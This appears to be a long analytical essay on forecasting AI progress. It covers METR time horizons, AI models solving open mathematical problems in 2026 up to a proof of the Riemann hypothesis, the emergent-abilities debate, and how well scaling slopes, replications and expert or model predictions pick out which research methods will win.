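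Progress could still slow without reaching a ceiling. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A developer who raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but this can happen only once. After that, the amount of reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget.

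The results of 2026 count heavily against the turning points that Ge and colleagues estimated, but they cannot yet distinguish continued exponential growth from a stack of S-curves with a higher ceiling. Anyone can rescue the stacked model by adding a third curve, such as AI-assisted research, after progress has continued. The model is testable only if its supporters name the curves and their turning points in advance, as Ge and colleagues did. The next year should provide a better test, because doubling every 3.6 months would take a 40-hour horizon to about 400 hours by late 2027. A plateau near 40 hours would then be obvious even if the measurements were off by a factor of two, provided METR can build and time tasks that take a person ten weeks.

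## Did the ability to solve open mathematical problems arrive suddenly?

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether AI has gained a new capability. Mathematicians stated many of them decades ago, so nobody can adjust the criteria for success to suit a new model, and there is no existing answer to copy. At the start of 2026, AI had not solved any open problem of historical importance. In November, it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems.

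### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI's model earned 35 of the 42 points, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how Google's model explored several approaches in parallel before answering. Olympiad problems are hard, but the people who set them already know the solutions.

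The first open problems that AI solved were minor. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave batches of these questions to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning they announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. Hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

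GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and a second AI tool checked its logic. Barreto and Price chose the problem and worked out how to prompt the model. They had learned that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems sound easier than they were.

In February, eleven mathematicians set a harder test, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted. OpenAI gave the questions to a model still in training. It solved two at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that the model return to a promising approach, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first believed the model had solved another question, but that proof was wrong.

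The organisers ran the next round themselves and tested four systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The first historically important result came on 20 May. It concerned a problem from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and mathematicians generally believed that no arrangement could do much better.

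An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly distance one apart. Erdős's construction uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more pairs at distance one. For infinitely many values of n, the new arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

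OpenAI (2026) had been testing a general-purpose reasoning model, not specially trained for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance was on a problem where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. Staff chose the problems and helped to write the papers. An early version of the Astra model found the arguments and translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in early September. The problem is whether the equations of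 fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and it was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI followed this on 6 October with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases. Almost all came from a single AI agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

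One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The spacing depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all of them lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude only a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie beyond 7/8, which by symmetry rules out a quarter of the strip.

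Excluding zeros beyond 7/8 limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to about x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

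### Two ways of counting

A list of successes can't show how much the pace of discovery changed. Tao points out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made. It is better to count how many problems AI has solved from lists that mathematicians made before it could solve any of them.

By early August 2026, lists of open mathematical problems showed only a hint that solutions were coming faster. On five of the best-known lists, including the Millennium problems and a 1998 list by the mathematician Stephen Smale, AI had helped to resolve two problems and half of another. AI had solved none of the 78 computational geometry problems on one of these lists.

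The most useful of the five is a list of 100 problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. From 2019 to 2025 mathematicians solved 13 of them, just under two a year. In the first seven months of 2026 people and AI together solved two more and half of another. Even if the half-solved problem counts in full, chance could explain the increase. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, a seven-month period would bring three or more about one time in ten.

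Much stronger evidence came four months later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. At most 31 solutions in 34 years averages less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, about 70 times as high.

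The two counts differ mostly because of their dates. The Navier–Stokes result, the 372 October results and the Riemann proof all came after August. The December count is also weighted towards famous problems, which AI companies have most reason to attempt. Its pace cannot last, since at 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would all be solved in about a year.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided favouring famous problems by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. They gave each to an OpenAI model, then tried the unsolved ones on two successively stronger versions.

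| Round | Conjectures tried | Proposed solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18% |

About 84% of the 125 proposed solutions passed a check by a fresh copy of the model, so the models resolved roughly half of the conjectures, at a cost of a dollar or two per attempt. Many of these conjectures were easy to resolve. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check were objects that a specialist would have tried first. Some only exploited a mistake in the wording. For example, one was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

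Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 70 to 55 in this sample, but the results on better-known problems don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 problems that papers mention most, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Conjectures a few months old are more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes.

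### The dispute over emergent abilities

Long before these results, researchers argued about whether models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did far better than chance.

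Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Under exact match, an answer counts only if every digit is right. This multiplies the chances of success in the same way as a task with 50 steps. For a five-digit answer, if errors in the digits are independent:

| Chance that each digit is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong digits |
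|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jumps mostly became smooth improvements. The number of wrong digits falls steadily while the exact-match score rises sharply. They also created a jump where nobody had reported one, by taking small convolutional networks that read handwritten digits and giving credit only when a network labelled a whole set of digits correctly.

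Later work showed that scoring was only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until this measure passed a certain point, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. The paper used this to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the weaker ones.

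Exact match is the right rule for a conjecture, because a proof with a fatal gap does not prove the conjecture. A smoother score would not make the mathematical results less real, but the dispute is still a reason to look for a quantity that improved gradually before the famous problems were solved.

### Did steady gains cross a threshold?

Success rates on large sets of open problems are the closest thing to such a quantity.

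| Date and company | Open problems tried | Newly solved in full | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026, Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems in formal logic | 9 | 2.5% |
| October 2026, OpenAI | About 4,000 major problems | About 234 | 6% |

The problems, models and budgets all differed, so these rates do not form a proper trend. OpenAI's October problems were probably harder on average than the Erdős problems, in which case the table understates the improvement. Still, the rates may explain why success seemed to come from nowhere. The rate rose about tenfold in the nine months from January. If it had also risen tenfold in the previous nine months, a company trying all 700 Erdős problems in April 2025 would most likely have solved none, since the expected number of solutions would have been 0.4.

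Other evidence points to gradual improvement. OpenAI's model solved more of the First Proof questions as training continued. Jenne and colleagues found no sharp line between conjectures that models could and could not solve. Each stronger version solved some of the remaining conjectures, though it could also build on earlier attempts. Progress on benchmarks had already sped up with the first reasoning models, more than a year before the unit distance result.

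The dates also depend on when people started giving models these problems. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Alpöge describes giving the ten problems from August to Claude Fable, which was already on sale. With a generic prompt and no internet access, it solved five within a day. One was a problem in quantum computing. Henry Yuen, whose work the Astra proof extended, had tried it on GPT-5.5 a month earlier without much progress.

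Elliot Glazer, who follows AI mathematics closely, took Alpöge's result as support for his suspicion that Astra was not a step change. He thinks the step changes were two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and Sol, and partly attributes the ten results to a concerted effort to get the most out of Astra. Mowshowitz replies that repeating a result is easier than finding it, because someone has already identified the problems AI can solve. Both points have some merit. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, and Willison (2026) complained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many. Nobody can tell how large a step Astra was without that number or the same test on an older model.

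The change was sudden partly because few people had tried AI on long lists of open problems before late 2025. As with convolutional networks before the 2012 ImageNet challenge, progress could not be seen until someone tested for it.

Steady but very fast gains crossing a threshold therefore explain much of what happened. Less than eleven months separate Problem 728 from the Riemann hypothesis, and many experts did not see the later results coming. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had regarded October's partial Riemann result as "complete science fiction". The experts' surprise shows that people misjudged the trend, not that the models improved in a single leap.

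### A check from outside mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of problem-solving. It puts a model in small interactive games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

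Steady improvement could produce this result, even though it also looks like a leap. If a model scored 1% in March and its odds of success doubled every month, it would score 4% in May, 14% in July, 39% in September and 72% in November. Scores from two dates are too few to confirm that the improvement was this regular, but they do show that rapid recent gains are not limited to mathematics.

The score also depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. Developers can also train for that kind of task once a benchmark is public, so some of the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar situations outside the games.

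### Why other work has not improved as quickly

Gains in image recognition did not bring equal gains in radiology or driving, and the gains in mathematics have been just as uneven. AI has greatly increased the number of security flaws found in software. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. At least 18 of the 39 were credited to AI.

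Progress in making algorithms faster showed no such change up to August. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and AI had not lowered the best proven upper bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five of the records but only a small share of the total speedup.

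This is puzzling, because a program can check that an algorithm is faster about as easily as it can check a proof. Easy checking therefore cannot be the whole reason AI advances quickly in some fields. People may have spent much less on using AI for these tasks, decades of work may have left fewer easy improvements, or companies may be keeping their best results secret.

Even within mathematics, solving problems is only part of the work. Tao describes a process that includes finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, having other mathematicians absorb it and adding it to textbooks. AI has sped up the first two stages most. It often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

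Practical benefits are further off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Tao thinks many applications also have to wait until a result becomes part of its field's standard theory, which he considers the slowest stage and the hardest for AI to speed up.

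## Can the value of a new method be judged in advance?

In 2011 convolutional networks were already beating other programs at reading Chinese characters and recognising traffic signs, but few researchers expected neural networks to take over the field. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos recalls that if someone had written in 2011 that deep learning would soon be front-page news, he and his colleagues would have thought the writer was "smoking something really strong" (Hao, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, 2019).

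### Why a general method can look useless for decades

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist Gwern asks whether people who ignored neural networks, Gwern included, were wrong or just unlucky. Gwern's answer begins with "the sweet shortcut". While computers are slow and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, as they did when they designed image features by hand. A general method does worse because it has to learn everything from examples. It might win with a million times more compute, but nobody can test that yet.

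Money then goes to the shortcut. The general method needs many failed experiments before anyone finds the techniques that make it work, and nobody wants to fund those experiments because the method has no good results. Gwern calls this an epistemic trap. It ends only when hardware becomes cheap enough for researchers to run the failed experiments on almost no budget. By then, computers are far more powerful than they had to be for the method to first succeed, so results improve very quickly. Gwern believes that if researchers had known the right techniques from the start, they would have seen capabilities rise gradually from the 1980s.

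Parts of the history of convolutional networks fit this well. The breakthrough came on cheap gaming cards, after years in which neural networks were out of fashion. Suitable computers already existed in 1997, when the fastest supercomputer, ASCI Red, could do about a trillion operations a second. At full speed, it could have trained AlexNet in five or six days. But nobody would have lent out a supercomputer to test a method whose best results were on handwritten digits, least of all for the dozens of failed runs that would have come first.

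Other parts of the history fit less well. A supercomputer would have been little use without a million labelled photographs, and Fei-Fei Li did not collect hers because neural networks had become promising. Convolution is also something of a shortcut, since it builds in knowledge about images. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared networks by how closely their activity matches that of the primate visual system. Convolutional designs matched it fairly well even before training, while designs with fewer built-in assumptions needed much more data to catch up. Convolutional networks were also already among the best methods for recognising digits in the 1990s.

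The trap is also a poor explanation for what happened in 2011. By then, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had published the beginnings of a graph of neural-network performance that a forecaster should have believed, though Gwern cannot remember any such graph. On small photographs, their lead over the best earlier result grew from 4% to 39% within about a year. Most researchers set this evidence aside because they thought the images were too simple.

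More generally, Gwern's argument cannot identify which methods will succeed. A general method that needs faster computers looks bad today, and so does a method that will never work. Telling them apart requires evidence about how each one improves as compute grows.

### A method that starts behind and wins

Suppose two methods have error rates that fall with compute C, measured in multiples of today's budget:

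error of A = C^(−0.10)

error of B = 1.5 × C^(−0.15)

At today's budget, B's error is 50% higher, but it falls faster. The two errors are equal when C^0.05 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

| Compute | Error of A | Error of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50% worse |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 34% worse |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 19% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 6% worse |
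| 3,300 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 25% better |

The faster compute budgets grow, the sooner B catches up. If compute doubles every two years, B needs about 23 years. If compute grows as fast as it did for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, B needs about four years. Researchers could therefore dismiss a method that the next generation considers an obvious choice.

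A forecast therefore needs the slope of each method as well as today's ranking. The measured slopes of LSTMs and transformers differ in this way. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten network designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights and found that the best design changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.45 against 2.47, but behind at the largest, with 1.55 against 1.49. The Performer, a variant whose form of attention needs less computation, improved by only 2.7% between two of the middle sizes, while the ordinary transformer improved by 8.4%.

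Of the ten, the ordinary transformer improved the most with scale, though it was not always the best at a given size. Choosing it in 2022 for that reason would have turned out well.

But measuring slopes does not always predict better than ranking results at a single size. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes up to a billion weights. They tested whether small models could show which collection would be best for the largest size. Picking whichever of two collections did better at a single small size, such as 150 million weights, was right about 80% of the time. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves to several sizes and extrapolating, but none gave better decisions for the same compute.

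One likely reason is that changing the text often shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope much. The ranking then stays the same at every size, and fitting a slope only adds noise. Slopes matter most when the methods are fundamentally different, as hand-designed features and convolutional networks were.

### How small experiments give the wrong slope

A small measurement error can greatly change a forecast of when two curves will cross. Suppose a researcher estimates B's slope from two runs, one with ten times the compute of the other. If the measured error in the larger run is 2% too high by chance, the predicted crossing moves from 3,300-fold to about 18,000-fold, and if it is 2% too low, the crossing moves to about 1,000-fold.

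The recent dispute over optimisers is an example. An optimiser is the rule that turns the results of backpropagation into changes to the weights. The standard one for language models, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a single grid and makes the change about equally strong in every direction. Its supporters reported that it needed half as much compute as AdamW, and supporters of other new optimisers made similar claims.

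Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, carefully tuning the settings of each optimizer. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the advantage that earlier papers had claimed for the alternatives came from poorly tuned baselines. Many of those papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a small model.

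The advantage also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Wen and colleagues predicted from this trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a different trend in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argue that large models take too much compute to tune thoroughly, so researchers have to carry settings over from small models, and that the right way to do this differs between optimisers. With rules they worked out for Muon, its advantage stayed at about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With a rule that works well for AdamW, it fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. A method can therefore seem to lose its advantage with scale only because its settings get worse.

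Comparisons between methods also have to be precise. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05. A 2% difference in loss is then equivalent to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly bad learning rate can hide a large compute saving or make one appear where there is none.

Later results mostly favour Muon. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) found almost the same slope, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a chosen loss, and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. If the slopes are equal, Muon's advantage persists at any size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW on a model with 72 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. That model used mixture-of-experts, and Muon processed twice as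 much text per weight update as AdamW, so the result does not directly test the 7-billion-weight prediction. It does make it less likely that Muon's advantage generally shrinks with size.

The ranking of optimisers also depends on how much text the models are trained on. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimiser when models trained on a normal amount of text, but that two others overtook it at eight or more times that amount. Muon's advantage over AdamW grew with more text and shrank with larger models. A slope based only on total compute mixes these two effects, so *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) tries to estimate them separately. Rankings can also change within a single training run. The learning rate normally falls towards the end, and the curves of different optimisers may cross several times as it does, so a comparison made halfway through can give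 the wrong winner.

The ranking can also depend on what happens after the main training run. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 models and then did 29,000 fine-tuning runs on them. Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. But once the models had seen enough text in the main run, those trained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less of what they had already learned. With fine-tuning on mathematics questions, AdamW moved ahead at 320 tokens per weight for models of 30 million weights, but at only 10 tokens per weight for models of 600 million. Nearly every language model now gets further training after the main run, so someone who relied on loss alone could choose the wrong optimiser. These models were tiny by current standards, though, so the trend across model sizes could also mislead.

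### Promising methods that faded

Capsule networks are a warning against believing in every elegant idea that does not yet work, which the story of AlexNet may tempt people to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who had been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong, had long thought that convolutional networks throw away too much information about where the parts of an object are. In 2017 he and two colleagues at Google published a design meant to correct this.

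A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a list of numbers instead of one. The list represents the probability that a part is present and features such as its position and angle. Each capsule uses this list to predict the larger object the part belongs to. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule. This step, called routing, repeats several times for each image.

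Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits but struggled with more categories and more layers. *Using dynamic routing to extract intermediate features for developing scalable capsule networks* (2019) named poor scaling to many categories as one of the main concerns about the design, because agreement between capsules becomes much more complicated. *Limitation of capsule networks* (2019) proved that the existing designs had a weakness that made deep versions harder to train, and proposed a remedy. Both papers reported improvements, but scaling was still a problem in 2023, when *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* appeared. In one network with six layers of capsules, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead, meaning they contributed nothing.

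Convolutional networks had also started with handwritten digits, so success on that simple task did not distinguish them from capsule networks. On harder tasks, with more categories and more images, the lead of convolutional networks grew, while capsule networks ran into more problems. Capsules may still need better hardware or a missing technique, as Gwern's argument would allow, but the same defence could be made for every failed method, and nothing in the published results suggests a rate of improvement that would justify it here.

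Forecasters have also dismissed methods too early. For the 2019 article in MIT Technology Review, Hao downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial-intelligence section of a large online archive and counted which terms appeared each year. The counts showed a shift from hand-written rules to machine learning in the early 2000s, a boom in neural networks after 2012, and then a rise in reinforcement learning. Hao also wrote that a different technique had led in almost every decade, with knowledge-based systems leading in the 1980s and support vector machines in the 2000s. Domingos saw no reason for the 2020s to be different, so Hao concluded that the era of deep learning might soon end.

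The era of deep learning did not end. Transformers and reasoning models, which now lead in language, mathematics and programming, are deep neural networks. The article was right that reinforcement learning would become more important, but developers added it to deep learning instead of replacing deep learning with it.

Counting papers was a poor guide because it measures what researchers are writing about, not whether their method is still improving. Hao explains that knowledge-based systems declined because useful ones needed too many rules, which became too expensive to write. Deep learning had no comparable problem in 2019. The transformer had just set a much better record in predicting text, and larger networks were still doing better than smaller ones. Gwern, who followed the field in the same years, gave most weight to this improvement with size and came to believe that deep learning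 would last.

### What remains when someone else repeats the test

Most new methods never get as far as capsule networks did. When a paper reports a gain over a standard design, it is unclear whether anyone else will get the same gain.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and compared them using the same code and settings. Most made no meaningful difference. The changes that helped were usually small, made the model slower or larger, or came from people who had worked with the same code. To check for mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new versions. All six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

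The re-test was good at finding the few changes that did help. Three of them are now common in language models: SwiGLU, mixture-of-experts and a simpler form of normalisation.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on models of 1.2 billion weights and scored the models on 12 sets of questions. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance test by luck, so the study used a stricter threshold. Two changes passed it and five were clearly harmful. The better of the two, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. With the other, training broke down in all three attempts on a model of 3 billion weights.

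Loss sometimes predicted these scores poorly. One change to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points.

These re-tests may understate the gains from new methods. Neither group adjusted the settings for each method, and the work on Muon shows that a real gain can disappear under settings chosen for another method. But a change that works only after its inventors have tuned it is less useful to everyone else.

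Weak baselines are the more common problem in the other direction, and *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) measured their effect. Researchers often save money by comparing a new training recipe with the accuracy listed for a network in a public collection, instead of retraining that network. When this study retrained the comparison networks for 19 cases, only about a fifth of the apparent gain remained on average, although the apparent and remaining gains were only loosely related. In one case, a gain of 9.0 percentage points became a loss of 3.9. The listed accuracies were furthest below the retrained ones in the cases that had looked most promising. Selection would produce this pattern, since picking the largest gains from a long list also tends to pick the weakest baselines.

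### Can experts or language models pick the winner?

Researchers have also tested whether people can predict experimental results in advance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 pairs in their own areas. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

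Picking the most accurate expert in each area after the fact raised the score to 60%. That is an upper limit on what these experts could do, because nobody knew beforehand who would be the most accurate.

The researchers also built a prediction system from GPT-4.1. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024, while every test pair included an idea published later. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, but much of that difference could be luck. The evidence is stronger on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where the system scored 77% and GPT-4.1 without the special training scored about 51%. The test was stricter for the models than for people, because a model had to choose the correct idea both before and after the order of the two was swapped. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

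Accuracy fell to 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas. This figure may be closer to what a laboratory could expect, because published papers are selected, and the new idea in them usually outperforms the old one. Wen, Si and colleagues found little sign that their system favoured ideas just for being newer or longer, but they could not test every clue it might have used.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller model.

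| Who predicted | Test | Right | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 language pairs | 48.9% | 50% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 25% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | 1,585 pairs from several fields | 77.0% | 25% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 25% |
| Trained model with 8 billion weights | 869 language pairs | 77.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5 without special training | The same 869 pairs | 61.1% | 25% |
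| Best trained 8-billion-weight model | 705 newer pairs from other fields | 49.1% | 25% |

The last row is the most relevant to forecasting. For the 869 language pairs, Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the model had already learned which kinds of method were succeeding then. On newer ideas from other fields, such as predicting the properties of molecules, even the best trained version was right less than half the time. GPT-5 scored 46.0% on those pairs. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

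These experiments test predictions about which idea will win on current benchmarks with current compute, which wasn't the question that mattered for neural networks. In 2005, a perfect predictor of this kind would have recommended hand-designed features for photographs and been correct by the test's standard.

### Which signs to trust

The re-tests and prediction experiments make it possible to put rough failure rates on some common reasons for backing a method.

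| Reason to back a method | Test | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Its inventors report a gain | 19 transformer changes, repeated by others | 17 of 19 showed no clear gain |
| It does better at one small size | Pairs from 25 text collections | About 1 in 5 |
| A curve fitted to several small sizes favours it | The same collections | No less often than the single size |
| A gain at 1.2 billion weights | 8 transformer changes, repeated at 3 billion | 1 of 8 |
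| Most experts prefer it | 45 pairs of ideas | 23 of 45 |
| A specially trained language model prefers it | Published pairs | 23% |
| The same | Unpublished ideas | 36% |

The fourth row comes from tests by Zhao and colleagues, who took eight changes that had given positive results and tested them again in the larger model. Seven still helped, although most of the gains were small and their order changed. The eighth was the one that broke down in training. Repeating a test at a larger size, with a well-tuned baseline, is therefore the most reliable of these signs, but also one of the most expensive.

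These rates come mostly from small changes to an established design, and they may not hold for a method as different from its rivals as convolutional networks were. There are too few such methods to calculate a rate for them. In 2011, the most useful sign of convolutional networks' value was that their lead over other methods grew as the tasks got harder. Capsule networks would have failed this test. Nobody could have applied it to convolutional networks in the 1990s, because there weren't enough labelled photographs or cheap enough computers to try them on a much harder task.

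## What do these arguments imply for the next ten years?

Even without predicting which method will win, forecasters can estimate how large the biggest advances of the next ten years will be, how often they will come, and whether the conditions that produced past advances will last. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the size of advances in late 2021, and forecasters still disagree in similar ways.

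### Do well-funded fields leave large gains unclaimed?

Christiano observes that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and that the prospect of large returns attracts people to do it. So a small idea with a huge effect is unlikely to remain unused in a field where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for one. The Wright brothers could be first to fly because their aeroplane had almost no commercial value and few others were trying. By the time aircraft mattered to the economy, many firms were improving them step by step. Christiano thinks deep learning has already become an industry of this kind.

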